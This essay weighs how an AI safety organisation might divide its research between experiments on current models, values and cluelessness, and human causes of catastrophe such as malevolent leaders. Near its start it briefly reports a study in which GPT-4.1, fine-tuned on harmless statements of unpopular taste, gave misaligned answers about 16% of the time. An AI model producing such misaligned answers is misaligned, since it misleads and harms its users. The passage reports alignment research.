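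The best predictions of the changes came from data on other models, or on the same model after a different kind of prompting or training. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts were less accurate than these simple comparisons. Human psychology may still have suggested which traits to measure, but experiments were needed to show where the models resembled people.

Another experiment on CLR's list produced a result that would probably be hard to find by analogy. A researcher trained GPT-4.1 on harmless statements of unpopular taste in music, architecture and similar subjects. The model then gave misaligned answers about 16% of the time in tests unrelated to taste.

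However, experiments on present models also depend on those models resembling the future systems that most worry safety researchers. Hunter and colleagues found that strengthening a trait with the same method had similar side effects across models, but the side effects differed when they switched from training on example answers to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what it does. If results do not carry over between two ways of training the same model, researchers should be careful about extending them to systems that work on different principles. Someone who shares Byrnes's expectations could reasonably see today's language models as another analogy for future AI, and perhaps a worse one than the brain.

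For most questions about how AI systems learn and behave, present models offer a closer comparison than other subjects do, and researchers can repeat the comparison whenever a new model appears. A psychologist at a safety organisation can turn an idea about human minds into a prediction, test it on several models within weeks, and drop it if it fails. A historian who studies moratoriums cannot rerun 1939 to see what would have happened if Frédéric Joliot-Curie had agreed to withhold his fission results. Researchers could have language models play governments in a simulation, but they would need to check the results against real governments. Evidence from outside AI therefore remains hardest to replace for questions about how scientists, companies and states respond to a dangerous technology.

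## Research on values and priorities

Research on subjects such as ships or brains can improve an organisation's methods, but it can't show whether the organisation has the right goal. In *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world*, Vinding argues that altruists tend to settle on a cause too early, and supports this with a sequence of causes. A charity that wants to reduce suffering might begin with human poverty, then turn to factory farming because the animals far outnumber people, then to animals in the wild, and finally to catastrophes in the far future.

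Vinding puts values first because every later choice depends on them. Someone who wants to maximise happiness minus suffering would welcome a future with a vast amount of extreme suffering if it also contained enough happiness, while someone who mainly wants to minimise extreme suffering would try to prevent that future. Two AI safety organisations with these aims could need different research programmes even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

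Vinding suggests that an altruist spend at least a year on values, a year on causes and a year on interventions. Three years is 7.5% of a 40-year career. An organisation that expects transformative AI in four years can't spend the first three deciding what to do, but it could spend the same share of its researchers' time on these questions. For twelve researchers over four years, that would be 3.6 researcher-years, or slightly less than one permanent post.

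Vinding also argues that people who hope to influence the next million years should be willing to spend a few years working out what a good influence would be. The length of the future makes a good decision more valuable, but it doesn't determine how much time there is for research, which depends on how soon people have to act.

### Arguments that reverse a plan

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an argument or fact a *crucial consideration* if it would overturn an organisation's priorities rather than just adjust them. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), he describes a hiker who is working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load. The hiker then notices that the compass needle has come loose, so they could be walking in any direction, even if their calculations about water are right.

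In one of Bostrom's examples, a foundation considering whether to fund nanotechnology believes that the technology could produce terrible weapons, that somebody will develop it eventually, and that nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way. A project that starts early has less knowledge to build on, so it takes longer and leaves more time to prepare. The foundation therefore decides to push for a large project immediately.

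A single argument about the order of inventions reverses the foundation's decision to support the nanotechnology project. Superintelligent AI could remove the danger from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to reduce the danger from AI. If both are coming, people will have to face the risk from AI anyway, and it would be better to face it first. The foundation should therefore oppose the project, even though its goal hasn't changed and its beliefs about nanotechnology may all be correct.

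The next argument changes the recommendation again. Opposing the project would antagonise scientists whose cooperation the foundation needs, and a small group could hardly affect national funding. The foundation might achieve more by befriending the scientists and persuading them to add safeguards. Bostrom calls such a series of arguments a "deliberation ladder" and sees no clear reason to think this one is complete.

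Bostrom expects more of these reversals in plans for the far future than in ordinary life. Billions of people have tried to raise families and stay healthy and have learned from the results, but nobody has had that kind of feedback on shaping a civilisation over billions of years. Even a small improvement can therefore have unclear value. He imagines an administrator who sets up a mailing list for a computer science department. The list saves everyone time, but its largest effect might be to bring dangerous AI slightly closer.

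### What a better direction is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something that could change a decision. Suppose an organisation's current work produces one unit of value a year, and it spends 10% of one year's budget on studying its priorities, giving up 0.1 units. The study has a 5% chance of finding a direction three times as valuable, which would add two units a year. The expected gain is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 units for each year the organisation can use the finding. This equals the value given up if the organisation has one year left to use it, and rises to 0.4 units, four times the value given up, if it has four.

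In general, such a study is worth its cost if

p × (m − 1) × Y > c

where p is the chance of finding a better direction, m is how many times as valuable that direction is, Y is the number of years left to use it, and c is the cost as a share of one year's budget.

The most important assumption is that staff and donors would follow the finding. If there is only a one-in-four chance that they would, the study breaks even with four years left and loses with fewer. The calculation also assumes that:

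- The finding is correct. If the study is equally likely to produce a convincing mistake that leads to worthless work, the expected gain over four years falls from 0.4 to 0.2.
- The staff can do the new work immediately. If they need a year of retraining and achieve nothing during it, the gain falls to 0.25.
- Nobody else would have made the same discovery soon.
- The four years are really available. With the constant risk of h = 0.2 used earlier for the arrival of transformative AI, they are worth about 2.75 years in expectation.

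"Three times as valuable" also depends on a scale of value. An argument about ethics can change that scale, whereas an argument about the order of inventions does not. An organisation that came to care mainly about extreme suffering might judge its earlier work almost worthless, but by its earlier values the new work would be almost worthless too. The calculation makes sense in such cases only if, as Vinding assumes, the staff already care about the values they would hold after careful thought.

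The 5% figure is invented, and an organisation would have trouble measuring the real one. It could count how often its own research has changed its plans, but that rate may be too high for future research, because the arguments that are easiest to find have probably been found already.

### Actions that look good in many scenarios

*Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (Tomasik, 2013), an essay on CLR's website, begins with the case for safer seat belts. They prevent deaths, but the survivors eat meat, which harms animals. Safer cars also encourage driving and therefore car parks, which leave less room for wild animals that might have lived short and painful lives. More driving warms the climate, which could destabilise politics. Whether seat belts seem good or bad depends on where an analyst stops and assumes that the remaining effects cancel out. Some people try to avoid these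 reversals by choosing actions that should help however the details turn out.

Tomasik favours things that seem good across a wide range of futures, such as cooperation, democracy, institutions that help opponents compromise, and philosophical reflection. He leaves out economic growth and most technology because they could increase dangers as fast as they increase people's ability to cope. Much of this approach is preparing later generations to answer questions that people today can't.

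His main example is an altruist in 1800, who knew nothing of computation, game theory or most of modern biology. If this person had tried to pick one specific problem that would matter centuries later, they would almost certainly have picked the wrong one. Working for peace, wisdom and better institutions might have been close to the best choice.

Tomasik says he favours broad improvements over narrow plans for the far future because he is maximising expected value, not because he prefers safety. He doesn't think altruists should spend their lives playing chess with elderly people, for example, even though this carries almost no risk of harm. He argues that a narrow plan may be about as likely to do harm as good, which would put its expected value close to zero, while a broad improvement is more likely to have some benefit.

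Tomasik also doubts that work aimed directly at the future is vastly better than other research. In 2008 he asked people at what is now MIRI what they were working on. They described mathematics, philosophy and cognitive science much like the work of good academics elsewhere. He first concluded that the institute was less important than it seemed, and later that the academics were more important than he had thought. He would rather have 1,000 papers on future suffering and 1,000 on dung beetles than 1,001 on future suffering and none on dung beetles. But this only means that a thousand papers on beetles are worth more than the 1,001st paper on suffering, whereas a manager usually has to choose between a single paper on one topic and a single paper on the other.

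The argument supports a broad mission for humanity as a whole more than it supports a broad programme at an organisation with twelve researchers. Many governments, universities and charities already promote peace and democracy, so additional work there may achieve little. The altruist of 1800 could have known that peace was good without having any way to bring it about. Helping later generations is also less valuable if the decisive choices are a few years away, although wiser institutions could still improve those choices. Tomasik himself supported MIRI's work and wanted people to keep looking for specific opportunities.

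People with unusual values have another reason to hesitate. Someone who cares above all about suffering might not want to help wiser generations if they would still spread life, and therefore suffering, across space. Tomasik thinks wisdom would help such people on balance, because wiser majorities would be more willing to understand minorities and compromise with them, though he admits the conclusion is less certain for them.

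### Which AI scenarios favour mathematical work

Tobias Baumann, who co-wrote the essay on malevolent leaders, considered in *Strategic implications of AI scenarios* (2017) whether altruists should write mathematical papers on open technical problems or do broader work, such as spreading altruistic values. He thought the answer depended on how AI would develop.

If AI is likely to escape human control by default, technical work on control can change the whole future. Spreading values achieves much less, because human values would have little influence on what an uncontrolled AI does.

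A hard takeoff is a very fast rise from human-level AI to superintelligence. Baumann thought it would make loss of control more likely. It could also leave people no time to use laws, institutions or persuasion, so it favours technical work too.

Baumann, like Cotton-Barratt, thought an unexpectedly early arrival of advanced AI would favour technical work because few people would have worked on safety by then. This argument is weaker now that many organisations are preparing for an early arrival.

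If timelines are long or takeoff is soft, people will see AI systems fail in expensive and dangerous ways. Customers and regulators will then press companies to make their systems safe, and the resulting research budgets could be far larger than anything a small group can offer. Baumann thought policy work, or spreading altruistic values among AI researchers, might achieve more in this case. He made exceptions for technical problems that companies would still neglect, which could include preventing s-risks, and for a scenario in which ordinary safety methods stopped working once AI passed some level of ability.

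**AI that resembles an economy.** Superintelligence might be spread across many systems, with no single agent to control. It would then be hard to steer through technical research, just as industrialisation would have been hard to steer. A single dominant agent might still emerge later, but the AI systems that existed by then would influence it far more than today's researchers could.

If people greatly improve human intelligence before they build advanced AI, the enhanced researchers will be better at safety work, which makes early technical work less valuable.

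An engineer needs some idea of what an AI system will look like before trying to make it safe. Deep uncertainty about future systems therefore weakens the case for technical work more than for broader work, though Baumann noted that it could also weaken the case for focusing on AI at all. He suggested gaining expertise and credibility among AI researchers, which would be useful in any scenario.

Baumann leaned towards expecting a soft takeoff, fairly long timelines and AI that resembles an economy, so he was mildly sceptical of technical work on control, but didn't rule it out. A reader of his essay expected a fast takeoff, because an AI that became superhuman at programming could soon improve itself at everything else. Another reader answered that a brilliant programmer who doesn't understand chess can't write a program that wins at it.

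Baumann's analysis would give an organisation mixed results in 2026. The shortest AI timelines favour technical work, while the rapid growth of safety funding favours work that others neglect. Experiments on present models also give researchers a better idea of what they are trying to make safe than they had in 2017. Together, these points favour neglected technical problems over both popular technical work and a general campaign for better values. The analysis also compares research with advocacy, since spreading values is advocacy. A philosopher contributes to it only if the advocates don't yet know which values to spread.

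### When to stop

Priorities research may have no natural end, because each argument can lead to another. The Foundational Research Institute, as CLR was called until 2020, discussed this problem in *Identifying Plausible Paths to Impact and their Strategic Implications*, published in 2016 and based on an internal document from 2015. The institute had found crucial considerations so often that it expected more research to remain valuable for years. But it also wrote that it would eventually have to choose an intervention, to avoid getting stuck in research indefinitely. Until then, it would attract committed people, raise money and build a good reputation.

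The institute listed possible interventions and the conditions that would favour each. Some of them appear below.

| Aim | Example | When it might be the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Help in the near term | More humane slaughter of fish | A catastrophe is probably close, or years of research have not made the far future any clearer |
| Affect whether advanced AI happens | Draw people away from work on extinction risks other than AI, by honest argument or agreement | No less controversial option has a similar effect |
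| Affect whether people control AI | Direct money and talent to AI safety | The field still has room for funding, or neglects problems that matter most for suffering |
| Improve outcomes with controlled AI | Spread concern for suffering | Controlled AI is likely, but the amount of suffering could vary widely |
| Improve outcomes with uncontrolled AI | Make AI fail in less harmful ways | A practical method exists, and developers would use it |

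The institute ruled out trying to stop advanced AI, even if that would reduce suffering, because many other people care strongly about the good futures AI could make possible. It tentatively favoured ways of making AI fail less harmfully, which few others were studying. It also warned that spreading values might be too slow if advanced AI came very soon. The research had therefore produced a usable guess about what to do, but the institute set no date or test for ending the research.

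Under the value-of-information formula, with the figures used above, spending another 10% of a year's budget on this research is worthwhile if the chance of finding a better direction is above 1.25% with four years left, or above 5% with one year left. A study with a steady 3% chance of success is therefore worth funding with four years left but not with one, even if the researchers still have questions to investigate.

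Past reversals may help people estimate whether the next argument will change a plan. Tomasik imagines Andrew, who starts out slightly opposed to giving blood, with a score of −1. Five later discoveries, about saving lives, the environment, and the effects of people on animals, change his score by +3, −5, −2, +10 and −1. The average change is +1, with a standard error of 2.6, so Andrew can say almost nothing about the direction of the next one. A hundred discoveries with a clear tendency would justify more confidence. Magnus Vinding objected that new arguments can change a person's whole system of values and depend on one another in ways that make them very hard to model. The method is therefore more useful for showing that a plan is unstable than for proving that it is stable.

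### Whether anyone would act on the results

An organisation can do good research on its goal and then ignore the findings. Vinding describes several pressures that make this more likely. Visible action shows others that someone cares, while research on hard questions can feel like doing nothing. People also dislike questioning their colleagues' values. Vinding takes these pressures as evidence that altruists do too little research, but they also reduce the value of that research, because they make an organisation less likely to change course in response to it.

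Donors can be another obstacle. The institute expected that several of its possible interventions would be hard to explain to donors unfamiliar with arguments about AI and the far future. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy* summarises an argument that would probably be even harder to explain. It starts from the possibility that most copies of us live in short-lived simulations run by advanced civilisations. If so, every copy who helps others in the near term adds to the total benefit, but few copies can affect the far future. This could justify moving money from AI safety to immediate help, but a donor to an AI safety charity might reasonably decline to fund that.

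Reluctance to act on surprising conclusions can be sensible. Bostrom advises people to change their estimates by less than a new argument seems to require, since a later argument may point the other way. But the more an organisation discounts surprising conclusions, the less it should spend on research to reach them. Before starting a project, the organisation's director could ask the board and main donors which results would make them move staff or money. If they can't name any, the project needs another justification.

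### Cluelessness

Research on priorities may also end without a recommendation. In *Our Mission*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, then called the Foundational Research Institute, acknowledged that it was hard even to tell whether an intervention reduced or increased suffering, because the side effects extend into the distant future. Philosophers call the most serious version of this problem *cluelessness*. A clueless person can't say that one action's expected total effects are better than, worse than or as good as another's.

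Suppose a gift of malaria nets does ten units of good for the people who receive them. Reasonable estimates of its effects on everyone else, such as through population and economic growth, range from −1,000 to +1,000, so the total is between −990 and +1,010. If no estimate in that range is better justified than the others, a person who counts all effects has no reason to give the nets rather than do nothing.

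*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting aside, or "bracketing", such effects and deciding on the basis of the rest. In the example, the decision then depends on the ten units for the recipients. The paper doesn't assume that the unknown effects cancel out, since they may be enormous. It argues that they give no guidance and therefore shouldn't override a reason that does.

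Bracketing has two versions. In *bottom-up* bracketing, a person considers each beneficiary separately, leaves out everyone for whom the better option is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. In *top-down* bracketing, the person looks for the largest groups for which the combined effect is clear.

Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can disagree. Suppose an action gives 10 units to either Ann or Ben and takes 5 from the other, and nobody has any idea which of them will gain. Carl loses 1 unit either way, so the total is always +4. Bottom-up bracketing leaves out Ann and Ben because the effect on each is unclear, and rejects the action because Carl loses. Top-down bracketing counts all three and accepts it. Rejecting an option that has the better total in every possible case violates a principle called statewise dominance, which is a serious drawback of the bottom-up version. *Bottom-Up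 Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) nevertheless defends that version for its focus on individual people.

Both versions can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Someone with such preferences might pay for a series of exchanges and end up where they started with less money. Kollin and colleagues show that a natural extension of bracketing to a series of choices avoids this loss. Bracketing can also fail to give an answer. For example, a campaign against meat would help farmed animals but might increase suffering among wild animals by leaving them more land. If the combined effect is unclear, the campaign is better when counting one permissible group of beneficiaries and worse when counting another.

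### What this means for a long-term organisation

An organisation that accepted the paper's conclusion in favour of near-term aims would need to change more than its research agenda. If it wanted to prevent AI from killing people alive today, it could keep some of its work and justify it by its effects on those people. An organisation concerned with s-risks would find its work harder to justify this way, since most of the suffering it hopes to prevent would happen in the distant future. It might have to turn to global health or animal welfare, where its staff may have no comparative advantage.

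*Bracketing Cluelessness* had not led the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) to give up its long-term aim by December 2026. This doesn't show that CLR ignored its own research, because Clifton and his co-authors have doubts about the theory too. In a plainer account of the paper, he writes that they "aren't fully sold" on it, mainly because a new philosophical idea probably has problems that nobody has noticed. He also worries about how to divide up the effects of an action, since neither people nor regions of space and time work well as the units.

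*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that people may have little or no idea whether the long-term future will be good on balance. If this ignorance is severe enough, preventing extinction is less cost-effective than certain global health charities. The argument largely does not apply to CLR's goal of preventing s-risks, because that goal does not depend on the future being good on balance. CLR would still have to show that its work makes s-risks less likely.

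### Replies from defenders

Defenders of long-term work dispute that people are clueless about every attempt to influence the future. One reader of Clifton's account argued that spreading concern for digital minds could prevent suffering on a vast scale, while the obvious risk, that it annoys people, seems smaller and avoidable. Anthony DiGiovanni, a co-author of the paper, replied that people should by default expect unintended effects to dominate, and that anyone claiming an exception has to explain it in much more detail.

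Another reader pointed out that AI might soon kill the people who receive malaria nets, so AI safety could count as near-term help. DiGiovanni replied that he doubted any known intervention reduces the risk from AI in expectation, because its effect depends on unfamiliar processes that people have little evidence about. He also expected the best animal welfare work to do more good than AI safety work if the far future didn't count, though he was less sure of this. His first answer applies to AI safety research in general, including direct technical work, so an organisation that moved a philosopher's post to machine learning would still face it.

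Near-term work has similar problems. Stunning farmed shrimp electrically spares them suffering but adds cost. A commenter calculated that if the extra cost led people to replace more than about 0.04% of the affected shrimp with farmed fish, the effects on ants, mites and other soil animals would outweigh the benefit to the shrimp. The figure depends on rough guesses about how much such animals can feel, but it shows that a clueless organisation would need to do more research even after switching to near-term aims.

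Another objection to research on values is that humanity should first make itself safe and then settle ethical questions during a "long reflection". Vinding doubts that such a period will happen, since people would have to put off many things they want to do. Even if it did, they might not agree, or malevolent people might take control of it. An organisation therefore has to act on some view of what matters, and it can at least examine that view before committing most of its budget.

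An organisation can't yet use bracketing to decide how much to spend on this research. Clifton says the theory has no satisfactory way to handle decisions made over time, and therefore no satisfactory way to decide when to gather information. One commenter feared that people who bracket the far future would never learn enough about it to stop being clueless. Another thought that the value of information could still count if the benefits went to people the decision-maker isn't clueless about. Until somebody settles this, an organisation that takes cluelessness seriously has to use ordinary expected value, or its own judgement, to decide whether to study it further.

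## Research on human causes of catastrophe

A safety organisation with a long-term goal could try to improve the people and institutions that will make decisions about AI, instead of the AI itself. People decide when to release an AI system, whose instructions it follows and whether to stop after a warning, so even a perfectly obedient AI could do terrible harm for a tyrant. Two governments that distrust each other may also both skip safety tests that each would rather run.

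For this argument to hold, the organisation has to know how to improve leaders or institutions, and its work has to make a difference before the important decisions are made. Both are harder to show than that people affect the risk of catastrophe.

### Targeted and broad interventions

In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead distinguished two ways of helping later generations. A *targeted* intervention aims at a specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. A *broad* intervention, such as better education for talented young people, relies on benefits that nobody can foresee in detail. Most efforts fall between the two.

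Beckstead took broad work seriously because of what he called trajectory changes, which are lasting shifts in how the world develops. Preventing extinction would be an extreme example, but smaller changes can last too. Thomas Edison mostly sped things up, because somebody else would have invented the light bulb later if he had not. The US Constitution, by contrast, could easily have been a different document, and it is now hard to change. The first laws and treaties on transformative AI might be equally hard to change.

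In 2013, Beckstead thought that people could sensibly study existential risks one at a time. He thought smaller trajectory changes were too varied and unpredictable for that, so the best way to bring about good ones might be indirect, through education, science, politics or moral values. Nobody knew how broad or narrow the best opportunities were, which he considered a major gap in knowledge. In July of that year, his *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (Beckstead, 2013) offered preliminary thoughts on whether to prepare for specific pivotal challenges or to make humanity better at handling whatever challenges arise. 80,000 Hours' *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017) restates the distinction, describing targeted changes as very important in a few scenarios and general changes as helpful in many.

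*Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an article on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, distinguishes two senses of "broad". An intervention can be broad in the number of steps between the action and its benefit, or in the number of different paths by which the benefit could come about. Bed nets protect people from malaria by one path with few steps, while promoting peace could reduce existential risk by countless paths with many steps each.

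Having many paths to success can partly make up for each path needing many steps. Suppose a targeted project has a single path with two steps, each with a 70% chance of working. It succeeds 49% of the time. A broad project might have ten independent paths of five steps each, with a 50% chance at every step. Each path has only a 3% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is 27%.

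However, a step can also do harm. The essay *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* argues that societies are too complex for anyone to shape their distant future with even moderate confidence, and that interventions may easily have the opposite effect. If each step has an 80% chance of pushing in the intended direction and a 20% chance of pushing equally hard the other way, the expected effect shrinks to 60% of its size at every step. After two steps 36% remains, and after five steps 8%. Extra paths each add a small expected effect, but they don't make any path more reliable.

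Supporters of broad work usually appeal to history, as Tomasik did with his altruist of 1800. In Beckstead's version, someone in 1500 reads about a telephone in a novel. That person could do more to help future people communicate by teaching or defending science than by drafting telephone designs.

Toby Ord replied that these comparisons may mislead, because most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century. Someone worried about AI today can examine an early version of what they fear, but the reader in 1500 could not. Ord also pointed out that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times as much funding as targeted ones. If the ratio is 20,000 and returns are logarithmic, doubling all broad work would have to do 20,000 times as much good as doubling all targeted work for the next dollar to do equal good in either.

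That figure rules out a general programme for better schools or world peace at an organisation with twelve staff, but it is much less relevant to a narrow question within politics or psychology that hardly anyone has studied.

### Risk factors

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, Tobias Baumann borrowed the concept of a *risk factor* from disaster prevention. A risk factor makes dangers more likely or worse without being a danger in itself. Poor government, for example, doesn't cause any particular disaster, but it can obstruct the response and so increase the damage. Baumann preferred to study such factors because detailed scenarios of how s-risks might come about are very speculative.

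Work on a risk factor is attractive because the factor affects several risks at once. Suppose there are three separate risks of 10%, 4% and 1%, and removing one factor would cut each by a tenth. The total would fall by 1.5 percentage points, and a project aimed only at the largest risk would have to cut it by 15% to achieve the same reduction. But a small organisation can rarely remove a factor as large as distrust between great powers. If it removed a thousandth of that distrust, the targeted project would need to cut the largest risk by only 0.015% to match it.

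Some factors mainly affect s-risks, while others also make extinction or near-term suffering more likely. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* describes these shared factors as possible common ground between people with different aims. Working on them therefore has a practical advantage for an organisation whose staff disagree about whether to prioritise preventing extinction or reducing suffering.

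### The case about malevolent leaders

The essay on dictators by Althaus and Baumann applies this approach to personality. It starts from the observation that people who score highly on one dark trait, such as sadism or psychopathy, usually score highly on the others. Some psychologists propose that a general "dark factor" underlies all of these traits, much as general intelligence underlies different mental abilities. The traits are fairly stable over a lifetime and partly heritable, and there is no established treatment.

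People with such traits often want power, and conditions such as state collapse help them get it, because anyone reluctant to betray or kill rivals is at a disadvantage. A leader's character also seems to affect how they use power. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. Althaus and Baumann accept that the historical pattern could mislead, since historians and journalists may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who caused disasters.

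Advanced AI could make such a leader much more dangerous. A risk-taker running an AI project might ignore warning signs and skip precautions. A person who readily makes threats is more likely to turn a dispute into a catastrophe. If a dictator's mind could be copied into a computer, the dictatorship might continue after the dictator's death.

Althaus and Baumann concede that extremist ideologies have plausibly affected history much more than leaders' personalities have. They focused on personality anyway, because tens of millions of people already oppose those ideologies or work for stable government, and have probably found many of the best ways to do so. Their argument is about marginal returns, so it doesn't depend on personality being the main cause of atrocities.

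They propose four kinds of measure, without putting numbers on their promise.

| Measure | The essay's judgement | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of malevolence that a clever liar can't fool | Promising | Hard to develop, and powerful people may refuse them |
| Less combative politics, and stronger norms against malevolent leaders | Worth exploring | Many good ideas, such as the separation of powers, are already in use |
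| Screening the first people whose brains are copied into computers | Crucial if the technology arrives | The technology doesn't exist |
| Selecting embryos against extreme dark traits | Research now, but public advocacy would be premature | Severe risk of misuse, and a delay of decades |

The first two measures would take longer to have an effect than the others. The essay cites an estimate that synthesising a whole human genome might become affordable for large research projects around 2035. A child born that year would be 35 in 2070. If the yearly rate of arrival of transformative AI is h = 0.05, the chance that it has not arrived by then is about 11%. Tests for adults could matter much sooner.

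### Testing for malevolence

Existing tests mostly rely on interviews or self-reports, and they identify the wrong people. The best-known measure of psychopathy has 20 items in two groups. One covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, sudden anger and lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people score high on the first group and low on the second, since self-control keeps them out of prison and away from psychiatrists. *Reimagining Malevolence*, a 2024 primer, similarly argues that current measures identify the people who do the most visible harm, who may not do the most harm overall.

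Colleagues and former friends could rate a candidate instead, but a skilled manipulator may have charmed or bribed them. Physical measures are harder to fake. Clare Diane, who has written about malevolence for effective altruists, described an experiment in which people who scored higher for "meanness" had pupils that widened slightly less when they saw or heard emotional material. The correlations were far too weak for screening. Brain scans are also difficult to calibrate, because researchers need people they know to be malevolent, and the known cases are mostly those who got caught.

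Even a good test would make many mistakes, because extreme malevolence is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are highly malevolent, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 59 people, of whom only 9 are highly malevolent. A positive result might justify a closer look at a candidate for a very powerful post, but not a public accusation.

A test also reduces the danger only if someone uses it. Suppose a research programme has a 20% chance of producing a sound test in time, a 10% chance of getting the relevant company or government to adopt it, and a 50% chance that the test then keeps out a person who would otherwise have got the job. The programme removes 1% of the danger. Raising the chance of adoption to 30% would triple that figure, while making the test infallible would only double it, so a psychologist may be the wrong first hire.

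### How readers received it

Several readers of the essay also worried about adoption. One pointed out that employers could already test for psychopathy and mostly don't. This reader suspected that companies like the Myers-Briggs personality test because nobody can get a bad result. A defender of the proposal answered that at least 5,000 companies used honesty tests in 1984, and that employers gave about 1.7 million lie-detector tests in 1985, before these tests became illegal in 1988. People can fool both kinds of test fairly easily, so employers might welcome something better.

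Testing is harder in elections, because no employer can insist on it. For example, staff who handle secrets commonly have security clearances, but a Czech reader believed that the Czech president didn't have one.

Another reader rejected the focus on character. In *The Dictator's Handbook*, the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that dictators stay in power by rewarding a small group of generals and officials, so their policies depend on whom they need to please. The reader added that torture is more common in autocracies with several parties than in one-party states, which is easier to explain if rulers use torture to enforce limits on dissent than if they torture out of cruelty. A researcher working on malevolence replied that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all ran one-party states with a great deal of torture, and that Hitler and Stalin seem to have personally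 ordered some of it when it served no purpose.

Both could be right, because institutions may explain most differences between countries while character still explains some of what the worst rulers did. But the objection weakens the essay's case for psychology. If a constitution can stop a cruel president from killing rivals, better constitutions protect against every cruel president, including those no test would catch. Diane responded to the similar argument that good governance is the more important and tractable target. She disputed that the two approaches exclude each other, and observed that most research on good governance seems to look at whole systems. That leaves open who rises to the top within them.

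Readers also worried that a totalitarian state could use a test of malevolence to find independent-minded people, and that politicians could use the label to smear opponents. One proposed safeguard was to keep results private and use them only for posts such as senator or head of a leading AI company. A movement that excludes narcissists may also lose to one that doesn't, if narcissists are better at inspiring supporters.

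The version of the proposal that applies to AI companies is the most practical for a safety organisation. There are few such companies, and their boards can set conditions that no electorate could impose. Research on how boards should vet and remove chief executives needs no new brain-scanning technology and could be finished in months. It would also be closer to AI strategy research than to the psychology of dictators.

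Follow-up work has been modest. CLR funded Althaus's work on the essay and later shifted the subject towards AI systems. The EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* lists a few later contributions, including three essays from 2024 on what malevolence is and how to measure it. One argued that progress should be possible because so few people had tried, and suggested trying out tests within effective altruist organisations. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* rates the problem as "sometimes recommended". It says that work on the problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that there are fewer good openings than in the organisation's top priorities.

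One of the essay's authors has since become more pessimistic about technological remedies and more hopeful about ordinary ones, such as investigative journalism, prizes and legal funds for whistleblowers, and training people to recognise manipulators. None of these requires much new research, so if they are the best remedies, the essay may have been worth writing without justifying a permanent research team.

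### Polarisation and public knowledge

The same argument applies to other human causes of catastrophe. In a polarised country, a party may oppose a sensible AI law because its rivals proposed it, or repeal the law after the next election. Althaus and Baumann add that bitter political fights favour ruthless candidates, and mention electoral reform and rewards for cooperation between parties as possible remedies. Public knowledge also matters, because voters and officials will find it hard to respond to a warning if they can't agree on what AI systems have done.

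It is much less clear what a safety organisation could do about either. Supporters of investigative journalism cite Kelsey Piper's reporting on OpenAI. Sceptics answer that many people now live in echo chambers, and that voters mostly follow group loyalty and the state of the economy. One supporter replied that a few percent of voters decide many elections, and that journalism may have most influence before a party has united behind a candidate. Changing social media recommendations would probably have more effect, but the platforms' owners control them. AI tools that help people check claims may be more promising, because they can reach many users and a safety organisation may have relevant skills.

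These fields are also large. Suppose 10,000 people study polarisation and 1,100 work on AI safety. If returns are logarithmic, an extra polarisation researcher does as much good as an extra AI safety researcher only if doubling the work on polarisation would be worth about nine times as much as doubling the work on AI safety. This comparison doesn't apply to questions the 10,000 have neglected, such as how to keep AI safety from becoming a cause that only one party supports. CLR's policy of letting individual researchers look into polarisation, without organising a team, suits narrow questions like this.

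### Suspicious convergence

When someone who has always loved political science concludes that AI safety needs it, the coincidence is another reason for doubt. In 2013 an online commenter suggested that donors to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, might also be doing the most they could about superintelligence, because a prosperous humanity would be better placed to deal with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, replied that a charity that might be the best at saving lives now was very unlikely to be the best at influencing advanced AI as well. He thought this about as likely as a local kitten shelter being the best way to save human lives, and the commenter conceded the point.

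Gregory Lewis (2016), in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, developed this into a general warning. In his example, Oliver tells Eleanor that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver answers that donating to the opera is best for that too. Eleanor should suspect that Oliver likes opera and is looking for reasons to support it.

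Her suspicion has a statistical basis. With 20 options and two unrelated aims, the chance that the same option is best for both is 5%. A positive correlation between the aims raises that chance, but usually not enough to make the coincidence likely. People who serve fast tend to be good at tennis, but the fastest servers are not the best players, because other skills matter too. At the extremes, people may also have to sacrifice one aim for the other. The coincidence is less surprising when there are few options or the aims are closely related. With only two options and a correlation of 0.5 between normally distributed scores, the same option is best for both two-thirds of the time.

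Lewis thought that Oliver might be biased and still be correct, but that Eleanor should discount what he tells her and look for signs that he stopped thinking once he reached the answer he wanted. A typical sign is that someone lists the benefits of their subject for the new aim, says that direct work on that aim is very speculative, and never compares the two.

The objection applies to claims that something is *best*, but has little force against claims that it is useful. Althaus and Baumann argue that keeping malevolent people out of power would be good on almost any moral view, which is quite believable because most moral views condemn tyrants. It would be much more surprising if this work were also the top priority on each of those views, but Althaus and Baumann don't claim that it is.

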